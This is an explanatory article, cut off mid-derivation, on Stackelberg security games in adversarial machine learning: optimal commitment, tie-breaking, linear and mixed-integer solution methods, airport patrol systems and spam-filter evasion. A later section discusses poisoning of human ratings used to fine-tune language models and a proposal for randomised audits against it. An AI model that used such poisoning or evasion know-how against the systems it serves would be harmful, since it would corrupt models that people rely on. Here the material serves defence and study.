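# Stackelberg security games in adversarial machine learning: what can be solved exactly, and what cannot

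## What does it mean for a defender to commit first and an attacker to respond?

A Stackelberg game is a model from game theory in which a leader commits to a decision and a follower, having seen it, picks its own best reply. The model comes from economics, where the usual example is a firm that sets its output before a competitor does. It later became popular in security work. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes software built on it that plans checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and assigns US air marshals to flights. Researchers also use it in adversarial machine learning, which studies learning systems that somebody is trying to fool or corrupt. There the leader, usually called the defender, trains a model such as a spam filter, and the follower, usually called the attacker, alters the data to get past it.

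To play well, the defender has to compute the best commitment. For some versions of the game, an algorithm can find it and prove that no better one exists. For most versions that arise in machine learning, nobody has such an algorithm. A common claim is that a game is tractable exactly when it reduces to a quadratic program, one class of optimisation problem. Judging that claim requires a precise definition of the game and a rough idea of which optimisation problems have algorithms that guarantee the best solution.

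### Two players with two moves each

Each player has a set of possible decisions and a payoff, or utility, for every combination of the two players' decisions. In the following game, the defender picks a row and the attacker picks a column. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff, and the second is the attacker's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

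Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through the same game with every defender payoff lower by one, which changes nobody's preferences.

If both players choose at the same moment, the defender plays Up, because it gives the defender one more than Down in either column. The attacker can foresee this and plays Left, which gives the attacker 1 against Up, while Right gives 0. The defender then gets 2. Each decision is a best response to the other, meaning that no alternative would give that player more against the opponent's decision. A pair of decisions that are best responses to each other is a Nash equilibrium.

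Now suppose the defender moves first, and the attacker sees the move before responding. The defender cannot change it afterward. If the defender commits to Up, the attacker plays Left and the defender gets 2, as before. If the defender commits to Down, the attacker's best response is Right, and the defender gets 3. Committing to Down is better for the defender, even though Down is the worse row in both columns, because it changes the attacker's response.

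The defender's commitment must be binding. Conitzer points out that merely announcing Down would achieve nothing, because the defender could then gain one more unit by switching to Up. The attacker would expect the switch and play Left. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender makes the binding commitment that gives it the highest payoff when the attacker plays a best response, and the attacker plays that response.

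The defender can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over decisions from which the player draws one. (A single decision is a pure strategy.) Let $p$ be the probability of Up. The attacker's average payoff is $p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right, so the attacker prefers Right when $p$ is below one half. Against Right, the defender's average payoff is $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$. This is 3.49 at $p = 0.49$, and the defender can get as close to 3.5 as desired by moving $p$ closer to one half. If $p$ is above one half, the attacker switches to Left, and the defender's payoff drops to $1 + p$, which is at most 2.

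This assumes that the attacker sees the probabilities but not the result of the coin toss. A defender who reveals the result before the attacker responds has committed to Up or to Down, and can get no more than 3.

### Ties

At exactly $p = 0.5$, the attacker gets 0.5 from either column, but the defender gets 3.5 if the attacker picks Right and 1.5 if the attacker picks Left. The definition of the equilibrium therefore needs a rule for breaking ties, and two are in common use. In the optimistic solution, also called the "strong" Stackelberg equilibrium, the attacker picks the best response that is best for the defender. In the pessimistic or "weak" solution, the attacker picks the one that is worst for the defender.

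Under the optimistic rule, the defender's best commitment in the small game is the 50/50 mixture, which yields 3.5. Under the pessimistic rule, there is no best commitment. The 50/50 mixture yields only 1.5. As $p$ approaches one half from below, the payoff rises toward 3.5 but never reaches it, so for any $p$ just below one half, a slightly larger one is better.

How the attacker breaks ties usually has little effect on the payoff the defender can achieve. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, give a complete analysis of finite games with mixed commitments and show that the optimistic and pessimistic values coincide in almost all of them. Tie-breaking matters more for the commitment itself. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimistic equilibrium unstable if the attacker has another best response, at the same commitment,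 that leaves the defender strictly worse off. They prove that when both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is unique, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. So when the defender needs to randomise in such a game, the standard solution relies on the attacker breaking a tie in the defender's favour.

The defender can break the tie by lowering $p$ slightly, but the size of the margin matters. At $p = 0.49$, the attacker loses only 0.02 by playing Left instead of Right, and doing so, whether by mistake or out of spite, cuts the defender's payoff from 3.49 to 1.49. At $p = 0.4$, the attacker would lose 0.2 by playing Left, but the defender gets only 3.4 when the attacker plays Right.

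### When does moving first help?

Under the optimistic rule, where the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, a defender who can commit to any mixed strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues give the argument, which they credit to von Stengel and Zamir. The defender can commit to the strategy they would play in the equilibrium. The attacker's equilibrium strategy is still a best response to it, so the attacker will choose a best response at least as good for the defender as that one. Committing to a different strategy may give the defender a higher payoff.

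The argument holds only if the defender can commit to its Nash strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time, for an average payoff of 0, but a player who has to commit to one visible move loses every round. In machine learning, the defender usually deploys one fixed model, which is a pure commitment, so the guarantee does not automatically apply.

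Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game: one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. All other games are general-sum. For finite zero-sum games the theory is about as complete as one could wish. Conitzer (2012), in *Computing Game-Theoretic Solutions and Applications to Security*, uses this one, where the numbers are the defender's payoffs and the attacker gets the negative:

| | Left | Right |
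|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1 | −1 |
| **Down** | −2 | 1 |

A defender who plays Up with probability 0.6 averages −0.2 against either column, so the defender can guarantee −0.2. An attacker who plays Left with probability 0.4 holds the defender to an average of −0.2 in either row, so no strategy can guarantee the defender more, and the defender's mixture is optimal. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, in every finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies, the highest average payoff the defender can guarantee equals the lowest to which the attacker can hold the defender. The order of moves therefore makes no difference to the value of these games. Ties don't affect the value either, because an attacker who is indifferent between two replies leaves the defender indifferent as well.

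A spammer's contest with a filter is only roughly zero-sum. The spammer wants mail delivered, has no particular interest in the filter's other mistakes, and must spend effort on every alteration to a message. *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Dasgupta and Collins, 2019) reports that much of the literature assumes a zero-sum game anyway, and that Brückner and colleagues objected to this as too pessimistic. A defender who prepares for the most harmful reply, when the attacker has no reason to choose it, gives up payoff to guard against something that will not happen. General-sum models avoid this loss, but the minimax theorem no longer applies.

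### The game as an optimisation problem

In machine learning the decisions are usually vectors of real numbers, such as the weights of a model. Write $a$ for the defender's decision, $b$ for the attacker's, and $u_D(a,b)$ and $u_A(a,b)$ for their payoffs. The defender's problem is then

$$\max_a \; u_D\big(a, b^*(a)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad b^*(a) \in \arg\max_b \; u_A(a,b).$$

This is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem that has a second optimisation problem among its constraints. The defender's choice is the outer problem and the attacker's is the inner one. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, state that the usual treatment assumes that the defender knows the attacker's payoff function and that the attacker has exactly one best response to each defender choice $a$.

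Where both hold, one can in principle solve the game by backward induction, which means finding the attacker's reply to every possible commitment, substituting it into the defender's payoff, and maximising the result. Naveiro and Ríos Insua include a one-dimensional example that can be solved by hand. The attacker's payoff is $-3(b-a)^2$ and the defender's is $-(7a + b^2)$. The attacker does best by copying the defender, so $b^*(a) = a$. Substituting this into the defender's payoff gives $-7a - a^2$, which peaks at $a = -3.5$ with a value of 12.25. This solution depends on the defender moving first. If both players moved at once, the defender would want a lower $a$ whatever the value of $b$, so the game would have no Nash equilibrium.

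Ties can occur in continuous problems as well. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives a small example in which the leader minimises $|x| + y$, while the follower chooses $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $-xy$. The follower picks $y = 1$ for positive $x$ and $y = 0$ for negative $x$, and at $x = 0$ any $y$ will do. The optimistic solution is $x = 0$, $y = 0$, where the leader's objective value is 0. Under the pessimistic rule, the value at $x = 0$ is 1, and the leader can approach 0 from the negative side but not reach it, much as in the 2-by-2 game. The rule also affects the computation. According to *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025), an optimistic problem can be reduced to a single-level one if the follower's problem is convex and regular enough. A pessimistic problem in effect has three levels, because the solver must also track which of the follower's best replies is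 worst for the leader.

### Problems with a guaranteed best solution

Whether the defender can trust a computed answer depends on whether it is a global optimum, the best of all strategies, or only a local one, the best among nearby strategies. In the 2-by-2 game, the defender's payoff climbs from 3 at $p = 0$ to a global optimum of 3.5 at $p = 1/2$, drops sharply, and then climbs again to a local optimum of 2 at $p = 1$. An algorithm that starts at $p = 0.8$ and moves uphill in small steps will stop at $p = 1$ with a payoff of 2, and the payoffs nearby will not show that 3.5 was available.

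Convexity rules this out. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a function is convex if the line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. When one minimises a convex function over a convex set, every local optimum is global. (Maximising an upside-down bowl, a concave function, is the same task.) Four standard classes of convex problem form a ladder:

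| Class | What one minimises | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | a linear function | linear equations and inequalities |
| Convex quadratic program | a convex quadratic function | linear equations and inequalities |
| Second-order cone program | a linear function | bounds of the form "the length of this vector is at most that linear function", where the vector depends linearly on the unknowns |
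| Semidefinite program | a linear function of the entries of a symmetric matrix $X$ | linear equations, and $z^\top X z \ge 0$ for every vector $z$ |

Any problem in one row of the table can be rewritten as a problem in any lower row. All four classes have algorithms that reach the global optimum to any chosen precision in time polynomial in the size of the problem, though for semidefinite programs this requires mild conditions. Problems take more computation further down the table, and a large semidefinite program can be slow to solve in practice. The quadratic programs in the second row must be convex because a quadratic program with a non-convex objective can have many local optima and is hard to solve in general.

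The finite games above belong in the first row. In the zero-sum example, the defender maximises a number $v$ subject to $v \le p - 2(1-p)$ and $v \le -p + (1-p)$, one constraint for each column, with $p$ between 0 and 1. The first game needs two linear programs, one for each reply the attacker might make. The program for Left requires $p$ to be at least one half and gives the defender a best payoff of 2. The program for Right requires $p$ to be at most one half and gives a best payoff of 3.5, so the defender chooses the solution to the second program. This method works because the attacker has only a few possible replies. With a continuum of replies, the defender cannot solve a separate program for each one, and the requirement that $b$ be a best response to $a$ need not define a convex set, even when each player's own problem is easy.

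Quadratic programs are the second of these four classes. If some prediction game reduces to a second-order cone program or a semidefinite program, it has the same kind of guarantee, and then the claim that only quadratic-program cases are tractable is too narrow.

### Why the classifier moves first

The order of moves fits a deployed spam filter well. The operator trains the filter and deploys it, after which a spammer can send test messages, see which ones get through, and write the real campaign accordingly. Dasgupta and Collins explain that the learner is cast as leader because it usually publishes its classifier, and does so without knowing whether an adversary is present. They describe an algorithm by Lowd and Meek that needed only a few thousand queries to a spam filter to find disguised messages whose cost to the spammer was within 17% of the minimum. Operators do retrain their filters,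 so a Stackelberg game is best read as one round of a longer contest.

Korzhyk and colleagues note that the attacker needs to know only what the defender has committed to, whereas in a simultaneous game the attacker would have to know the defender's payoffs to work out what the defender will do. The defender, however, must know what the attacker wants. It is unclear how much a real attacker can observe, but assuming that the attacker sees the defender's commitment is a reasonable start for a public-facing classifier.

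Attacks of this kind leave the trained model alone and change its inputs at the time of use. Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, writes the defender's problem as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\delta:\, c(\delta) \le \epsilon} \; l\big(f(x_i + \delta;\theta),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model $f$, $x_i$ is an input with correct label $y_i$, $\delta$ is the attacker's change to that input, and $l$ measures the prediction error. The function $c$ gives the cost of a change, and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. This is a zero-sum Stackelberg game in which the defender picks $\theta$ and the attacker then picks a $\delta$ for each input. In a general-sum version, the inner maximisation would use a different objective from the defender's.

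In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the adversary tampers with the training data before the model is trained. In Vorobeychik's formulation, the attacker replaces a dataset $D$ with an altered one, $D'$, to maximise some benefit minus a penalty for the alteration, and the learner then fits $\theta$ to $D'$. This is also a bilevel program, but the attacker is now the leader, because training is the inner problem. Vorobeychik calls these problems extremely difficult in general, and says that researchers tend to get around this by assuming the learning problem is convex, which lets them replace training with its optimality conditions. A defender can move first again by committing, before the attacker acts, to a rule for cleaning the data. Without such a rule, a method for computing the best model to commit to does not apply to poisoning, because the learner trains the model after the attacker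 has moved.

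## How are security games with a finite list of targets solved?

In the Stackelberg models used at airports, a defender has a list of targets and too few guards to protect them all. The attacker watches the guards for a while and then strikes one target. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) sets out the standard version, known as a Stackelberg security game. Each target $t$ has four payoffs. If the attacker strikes $t$ while a guard is covering it, the defender gets $U_d^c(t)$ and the attacker gets $U_a^c(t)$. If no guard is there, the defender gets $U_d^u(t)$ and the attacker gets $U_a^u(t)$. Covering a target never lowers the defender's payoff from a strike there or raises the attacker's.

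A pure strategy for the defender is an assignment of guards to targets. An attacker who saw a fixed assignment would simply strike somewhere else, so the defender randomises. The attacker learns the probability $c_t$ that each target has a guard, but not where the guards are on the day. A strike on $t$ then gives the defender an average of

$$c_t\, U_d^c(t) + (1-c_t)\, U_d^u(t),$$

and the attacker's average has the same form.

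These payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether it has a guard, not on where the other guards are. Ten guards can cover a hundred targets in about 17 trillion ways, but the defender needs to choose only a hundred probabilities, one for the chance that each target is guarded. If any guard can protect any target, every set of probabilities that adds up to the number of guards corresponds to some random schedule. This can fail when there are practical restrictions on the guards. For example, an air marshal who flies out also has to fly back, so the two flights are covered together, and some sets of probabilities match no possible schedule.

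### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard has to protect a terminal and a depot. The defender loses 10 from a strike on an unguarded terminal, 5 from a strike on an unguarded depot, and nothing from a strike on a guarded target. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Let $c$ be the probability that the guard is at the terminal. The defender's expected loss is $10(1-c)$ if the attacker strikes the terminal and $5c$ if the attacker strikes the depot.

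The attacker picks the target with the larger expected loss, so the defender wants to make that loss as small as possible. Raising $c$ lowers one loss and raises the other, and the best choice is $c = 2/3$, where they are equal. The guard then spends two thirds of the time at the terminal and one third at the depot, and the expected loss is $10/3$, or about 3.33, whichever target the attacker chooses. If the guard never left the terminal, the attacker would strike the depot and the loss would be 5. If the guard split the time evenly, the attacker would strike the terminal and the expected loss would also be 5.

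Coverage is proportional to value in this example, but not in general. If the defender also owned a kiosk worth 1, the guard should never go there, because attacking the unguarded kiosk gains 1, less than the expected gain of 3.33 from attacking either of the other two targets.

### An attacker with different priorities

The zero-sum assumption made this easy. Now suppose that the attacker gains 5 from a successful strike on either target, while the defender's losses stay at 10 and 5. The attacker will go wherever the guard is less likely to be. This game needs one linear program for each reply, as in the 2-by-2 game earlier:

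| Attacker's reply | Condition for it to be a best response | Defender's loss | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the terminal | $c \le 1/2$ | $10(1-c)$ | 5, at $c = 1/2$ |
| Strike the depot | $c \ge 1/2$ | $5c$ | 2.5, at $c = 1/2$ |

The defender chooses the better answer, which is to split the guard's time evenly and lose 2.5 on average. This assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in favour of the depot, but raising $c$ to 0.51 makes the attacker strictly prefer the depot and increases the average loss only to 2.55. The zero-sum plan of $c = 2/3$ would lose 3.33 on average against this attacker, but no attacker could make it lose more. With an even split, the average loss rises to 5 if the defender has misjudged the attacker and the strike comes at the terminal.

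Conitzer and Sandholm published the general method in 2006. Let $x_i$ be the probability of the defender's pure strategy $i$, and let $R_{ij}$ and $C_{ij}$ be the defender's and the attacker's payoffs when the attacker replies with $j$. For each reply $j$, the defender solves

$$\max_x \sum_i R_{ij}x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i C_{ij}x_i \ge \sum_i C_{ih}x_i \ \text{ for every reply } h,$$

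where the probabilities $x_i$ are non-negative and add up to one. The constraints say that $j$ is a best response. If no commitment makes $j$ a best response, that program has no solution and the defender ignores it. The best of the remaining answers is the optimal commitment under the optimistic tie rule. With one kind of attacker, the number of programs equals the number of replies, and each program takes polynomial time, so the whole method does too. Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, later showed that the separate programs can be merged into a single linear program.

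### Several kinds of attacker

A defender often does not know which attacker will turn up. Suppose that nine attackers in ten value the two targets equally and the tenth values them at 10 and 5, as the defender does. The plan now has to allow for a combination of replies, one from each type. For $c$ between 1/2 and 2/3, the common type strikes the depot and the rare type strikes the terminal, so the expected loss is

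$$0.9 \times 5c + 0.1 \times 10(1-c) = 1 + 3.5c.$$

The loss is lowest at $c = 1/2$, where it equals 2.75. Raising $c$ to 2/3 would draw the rare type away from the terminal too, but would increase the loss to 3.33, so the defender does better by leaving the terminal exposed to the rare type.

Two attacker types with two replies each give four combinations of replies, one of which no commitment can produce. In general, $L$ types with $Q$ replies each give $Q^L$ combinations. The Harsanyi transformation treats each combination as a single reply by one composite attacker. One can then apply the method of Conitzer and Sandholm, but the number of linear programs grows exponentially with the number of types.

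Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, found a more compact formulation, which they call DOBSS. With one attacker type, it starts by adding a variable $q_j$ for each reply, equal to 1 if the attacker chooses $j$ and 0 otherwise. The defender's expected payoff is then

$$\sum_i \sum_j R_{ij}\, x_i q_j.$$

A further variable $a$ stands for the attacker's best achievable payoff, and a pair of inequalities makes sure that the chosen reply achieves it:

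$$0 \;\le\; a - \sum_i C_{ij}x_i \;\le\; (1-q_j)M \quad \text{for every } j.$$

The left-hand inequality ensures that no reply gives the attacker more than $a$. $M$ is large enough that the right-hand inequality has no effect when $q_j = 0$. When $q_j = 1$, the right-hand side is zero, so reply $j$ must give exactly $a$. With several attacker types, each type gets its own copy of $q$, $a$ and these inequalities, and the payoff becomes an average weighted by how likely each type is. The types share only the defender's commitment $x$, so there is no need to list the combinations of their replies.

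The payoff multiplies $x_i$ by $q_j$, so this is a quadratic program. Unlike the convex quadratic programs that train certain classifiers, it has a non-convex objective and some integer variables, which make it difficult to solve. For each type, Paruchuri and colleagues replace the products with new variables $z_{ij} = x_i q_j$. Exactly one $q_j$ equals 1, so one column in the table of $z$ values is a copy of $x$ and all the others are zero. Linear constraints can express this exactly. The payoff becomes $\sum_{ij} R_{ij} z_{ij}$, which is linear, and the result is a mixed-integer linear program with the same optimum.

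The whole-number variables still make the problem hard to solve. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the optimal commitment against several attacker types is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in the class NP, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The hardness comes from letting the number of types grow. If the number of types $L$ is fixed, $Q^L$ is a polynomial in $Q$, so solving a linear program for every combination takes polynomial time.

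DOBSS is therefore guaranteed to find the best commitment, but it may take a long time. Solvers for such programs use branch and bound, which fixes the whole-number variables a few at a time and discards any branch whose best possible payoff is below one already found. In the worst case the solver visits on the order of $Q^L$ branches, though Paruchuri and colleagues note that this seldom happens.

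Their experiments compared the speed of DOBSS with that of the older multiple-linear-programs method. A robot patrolled two houses out of a small neighbourhood, in an order drawn at random, and a robber who knew the probabilities picked a house. The researchers varied the number of robber types from 1 to 14, generated twenty random games for each setting, and stopped any run after 30 minutes. With two houses and 14 types, the older method took about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS less than 0.1. With four houses, the older method could handle at most five types before the cutoff. DOBSS handled all 14 within 400 seconds, although the robber types' replies can be combined in about 268 million ways. But its running time also grew exponentially, and with seven houses, almost every game with more than eight types ran past the 30 minutes. The experiments ran on a Pentium 4, so the times are long out of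 date, but faster hardware does not change the exponential growth.

The same experiments tested a method that computes the best Nash equilibrium and so ignores the advantage of moving first. With two or three houses, it gave the defender as much as the optimal commitment, but with four it gave almost 8% less, averaged over the games it could solve in time. An earlier heuristic, which limits how finely the defender can randomise, wrongly reported that many of the larger games had no solution, including about a fifth of those with seven houses.

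### Airports, flights and ports

DOBSS became the core of ARMOR, a scheduling program that Los Angeles International Airport was testing when Paruchuri and colleagues published their paper. Kim and colleagues list the airport, the US Federal Air Marshals Service and the US Coast Guard among the organisations that have since used security games to plan patrols or allocate staff.

The evidence that these systems were beneficial is weaker than the evidence that agencies used them. Kim and colleagues, citing two benefit-cost studies from 2020, credit security games with saving the US government more than $100 million. Milind Tambe, one of the four authors, also worked on DOBSS and the airport system, so the claim comes partly from a developer. A saving of that size also wouldn't show whether random patrols deterred attackers. Serious attacks on airports are so rare that comparing counts from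 before and after the change could hardly answer that question. The runtime experiments can't answer it either, because they measure payoffs inside the model, with attackers who behave as the model assumes.

### From guards to classifiers

In *Adversarial AI* (2016), Vorobeychik separates two features of a security game, the collection of assets to protect and the order of moves. He regards the order of moves as the major conceptual advance, and it carries over to problems with no guards to assign, such as spam filtering.

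One of his examples is a hospital that shares medical records with the names removed. The recipient sees a record and decides whether to try to identify the patient. If success is worth $V$ and an attempt costs $c$, the recipient tries only when the probability of success exceeds $c/V$. If the hospital knows this, it can blur details such as the postcode until the probability falls below that level. The follower has only two replies, to attack or not, and the leader moves first because there is nothing to attack until the data are released.

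In Vorobeychik's version of the spam-filter game, the spammer has an ideal message and looks for the closest version that the filter lets through. If the changes needed are too great, the spammer gives up. The learner can infer the ideal messages from the spam in the training data. If the filter uses only which words appear in a message, there are finitely many possible messages, and the learner's problem can again be written as a mixed-integer linear program.

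With thousands of words, however, the list of possible messages is far too long to write out. Vorobeychik describes a method that he and Bo Li published in 2014, which builds the list gradually by constraint generation. The solver trains a classifier against a few disguised messages, computes the spammer's best reply to that classifier, adds the reply to the list, and trains again. The process stops when the best reply is already on the list. If the solver has computed that reply exactly, the classifier is optimal. This guarantee covers one family of linear classifiers. Vorobeychik reports that the resulting classifiers withstood evasion much better than those from earlier methods, but were slightly less accurate when nobody attacked.

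### Randomising what to do with a prediction

That method still commits the defender to one fixed classifier. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* describes how a rational attacker can keep every attack just below a fixed alarm threshold. Randomising is the natural response, as it was for the guard, but it is less obvious what a classifier should randomise over.

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) studies the simplest case, where the defender has two classifiers and picks one at random for each input. The classifiers have error rates $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, with the second at least as accurate, and disagree on a fraction $\Delta$ of inputs. If the defender uses the less accurate one with probability $p$, an attacker who tries to copy the system will be wrong at least $\Delta \min(p, 1-p)$ of the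 time. The defender wants the attacker's error to be high and its own to be low, and weights these aims by $\beta$ and $1-\beta$.

As the more accurate classifier's lead grows, the best $p$ jumps from one half to zero. For $p$ below one half, each increase in $p$ brings a gain proportional to $\beta\Delta$ and a loss proportional to $(1-\beta)(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)$. Both rates are constant, so the defender should mix evenly if the gain is larger and always use the more accurate classifier if the loss is larger. For example, if the error rates are 6% and 4% and the classifiers disagree on 8% of inputs, an even mixture is best whenever $\beta$ is above 0.2. Vorobeychik and Li found much the same pattern when they modelled the attacks themselves. Even mixing was best against targeted attacks, and no mixing was usually best against indiscriminate ones.

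They also trained pairs of classifiers on email from the company Enron, giving each classifier half the features. Mixing the two made the system harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the training data grew, because the two classifiers became more alike.

Li and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, moved the randomness out of the classifier and into a separate decision about how to respond to each input. The defender uses the learned model to infer what attackers want, then sets, for each possible input, the probability of acting on it, for example by filtering a message or sending a file for forensic analysis. These probabilities can respect operational constraints, such as a limit on how many files the staff can examine. They serve as the coverage plan, with inputs in place of targets, and the attacker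 sees them before choosing how to disguise the attack.

The best probabilities solve a linear program, which is in principle easy. But an input with 30 yes-or-no features can take more than a billion forms, and each form needs its own probability. To reduce the size of the problem, Li and Vorobeychik write the decision rule as a combination of a small number of parity functions, which depend only on whether an even or an odd number of certain features are present. They also use constraint generation, which adds the attacker's replies to the program only as they are needed. They report that extensive experiments support the method, but describe its decisions as near-optimal. A rule built from a few parity functions cannot represent every possible policy, so the method loses the full linear program's guarantee of an exact solution, even though the game is finite.

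### Auditing AI systems

Kim and colleagues suggest returning to a game closer to the original, with auditors in place of guards. Their paper, which appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas, proposes three uses of security games for large language models and reports no experiments on them.

In the first, the defender audits the training data. Developers often fine-tune language models on human ratings of their answers, and a dishonest rater can corrupt some of these ratings. Kim and colleagues cite research in which poisoning 1–5% of them meaningfully shifted a model's output. The auditor can recheck only a fraction of the ratings and would commit in advance to a randomised rule for choosing which ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must tamper with the data before anyone can inspect it, so, as with other defences against poisoning, the defender moves first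 only by committing to the rule. Raters would rarely know the whole rule, but they might learn which kinds of work are rechecked most often. Kim and colleagues regard the assumption that the attacker knows the full rule as a cautious one.

They also propose using such games to divide reviewers among areas such as coding, medicine and law before a model's release. Coding errors may be more frequent but less harmful than medical errors, so the areas differ in their payoffs much as the terminal and the depot do. After release, they would use the same approach to decide which of several models, with different costs and reliability, should handle which tasks. The attacker here may be a person who looks for lightly protected tasks, or a stand-in for the worst possible failure.

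Every version requires payoffs, and Kim and colleagues describe estimating them as a central difficulty. For training data, the auditor would need to know how much harm a corrupted rating causes in the finished model, despite noise, collusion among raters and data that change over time. Errors in the payoffs cause errors in the plan. If the defender of the terminal and the depot thought the depot was worth 2 when it was worth 5, the guard would spend five sixths of the time at the terminal. The attacker would strike the depot for an expected gain of 4.17, a quarter more than under the correct plan.

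Other difficulties do not arise at an airport. Human experts, weaker language models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and there is no common way to model them as defensive resources. Records of past attacks may be too sparse to infer what attackers want. A task that involves several steps and tools is also hard to treat as one target. The proposal keeps the list of targets finite, so the linear and mixed-integer programs could in principle solve it. But somebody has to draw up the list, and Kim and colleagues describe the tasks that language models face as vast and open-ended, with failures that can be subtle, delayed or caused by several models interacting. An optimal plan for the listed targets gives no guarantee about failures missing from the list.

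## When does training a classifier against an attacker become a quadratic program?

A spammer who can adjust thousands of numbers by any amount has infinitely many possible replies, so the defender cannot solve one linear program per reply. For linear classifiers, two other ways of eliminating the attacker's optimisation problem can lead to a quadratic program. One uses calculus to find the attacker's best reply. The other replaces the attacker's problem with its dual, which requires the game to be zero-sum.

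### The Stackelberg prediction game

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) studies a defender who trains a spam filter on $n$ past emails and an attacker who then changes how emails are written. Each email $x_i$ has a label $y_i$, which is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. A function $\varphi$ turns each email into a vector of numbers called features, which might record the words it contains. The filter computes the score $w\cdot\varphi(x_i)$, where $w$ is a vector of weights, and blocks the email if the score is positive.

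The defender cannot train on emails that nobody has written yet. Instead, it works out how the senders would have altered the training emails in response to the filter, and trains on the altered versions. If $\dot x_i$ is the altered version of $x_i$, the defender's cost is

$$\sum_i c_{D,i}\,\ell_D\big(w\cdot\varphi(\dot x_i),\,y_i\big) + \frac{\rho_D}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The loss $\ell_D$ measures how badly the filter does on one email, and $c_{D,i}$ measures how much that email matters. The last term penalises large weights, a standard guard against overfitting. The attacker's cost is

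$$\sum_i c_{A,i}\,\ell_A\big(w\cdot\varphi(\dot x_i),\,y_i\big) + \frac{\rho_A}{n}\sum_i \frac12\big\|\varphi(\dot x_i)-\varphi(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

Here $\ell_A$ is the attacker's own loss, which need not be the negative of the defender's, so the game can be general-sum. The second term is a penalty for altering the emails, weighted by $\rho_A$. Because the distance is squared, doubling the size of a change quadruples the penalty. The "attacker" stands for everyone who sends email, including legitimate senders, who also dislike being blocked.

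### Why each email moves along the weight vector

Once the defender has fixed $w$, the attacker's problem splits into a separate problem for each email. Write $p$ for the email's original position in feature space, $q$ for its new position, and $c$ for its weight $c_{A,i}$. The attacker chooses $q$ to minimise

$$c\,\ell_A(w\cdot q) + \frac{\rho_A}{2n}\|q-p\|^2.$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $q$ is zero:

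$$c\,\ell_A'(w\cdot q)\,w + \frac{\rho_A}{n}(q-p) = 0.$$

Rearranging gives

$$q = p + \tau w, \qquad \tau = -\frac{n c}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'(w\cdot q).$$

So the attacker moves the email along the weight vector $w$, and $\tau$ determines how far. Moving it at right angles to $w$ would add to the attacker's penalty without changing the email's score.

The score at the new position is $w\cdot p + \tau\|w\|^2$. Putting this into the formula for $\tau$ leaves one equation in one unknown:

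$$\tau = -\frac{n c}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'\big(w\cdot p + \tau\|w\|^2\big).$$

One of the email collections that Brückner and Scheffer used has more than 540,000 features, but the attacker's reply for each email comes down to a single number. Their Theorem 1 uses this to turn the bilevel program into an ordinary one. The defender solves

$$\min_{w,\,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n}\; \sum_i c_{D,i}\,\ell_D\big(w\cdot\varphi(x_i)+\tau_i\|w\|^2,\;y_i\big) + \frac{\rho_D}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

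with the equation for $\tau_i$ as a constraint for every email.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The attacker's loss must be convex in the score, with a continuous derivative. Adding the squared distance then makes the attacker's objective strictly convex, so there is exactly one best new position, and setting the derivative to zero finds it. Several emails might share that position, but the filter gives them all the same score, so the tie-breaking rule does not affect the defender.

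The attacker must also be free to move an email anywhere in feature space, and every point there must correspond to some possible email. This assumption often fails for real features. If a feature is 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent, no email has a value of 0.8 for that feature. Restricting the attacker to possible emails would add constraints to the inner problem, and the best reply might then no longer be a differentiable function of $w$.

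The derivation also depends on measuring changes by squared distance. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, object that this can be a poor measure for text. When language models represent texts as vectors, the texts are often compared by the angle between their vectors, and a penalty based on that angle is not convex. Benfield and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with a constraint that the altered email stay sufficiently similar to the original. Their model allows any differentiable measure of similarity, but it no longer guarantees that the attacker has a single best reply, which Theorem 1 relies on.

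### A linear attacker

With the simplest attacker loss, $\ell_A(z) = z$, the attacker wants every score to be as low as possible and values each unit of reduction equally. The derivative is always 1, so $\tau_i = -n c_{A,i}/\rho_A$, a constant that the defender can compute before training.

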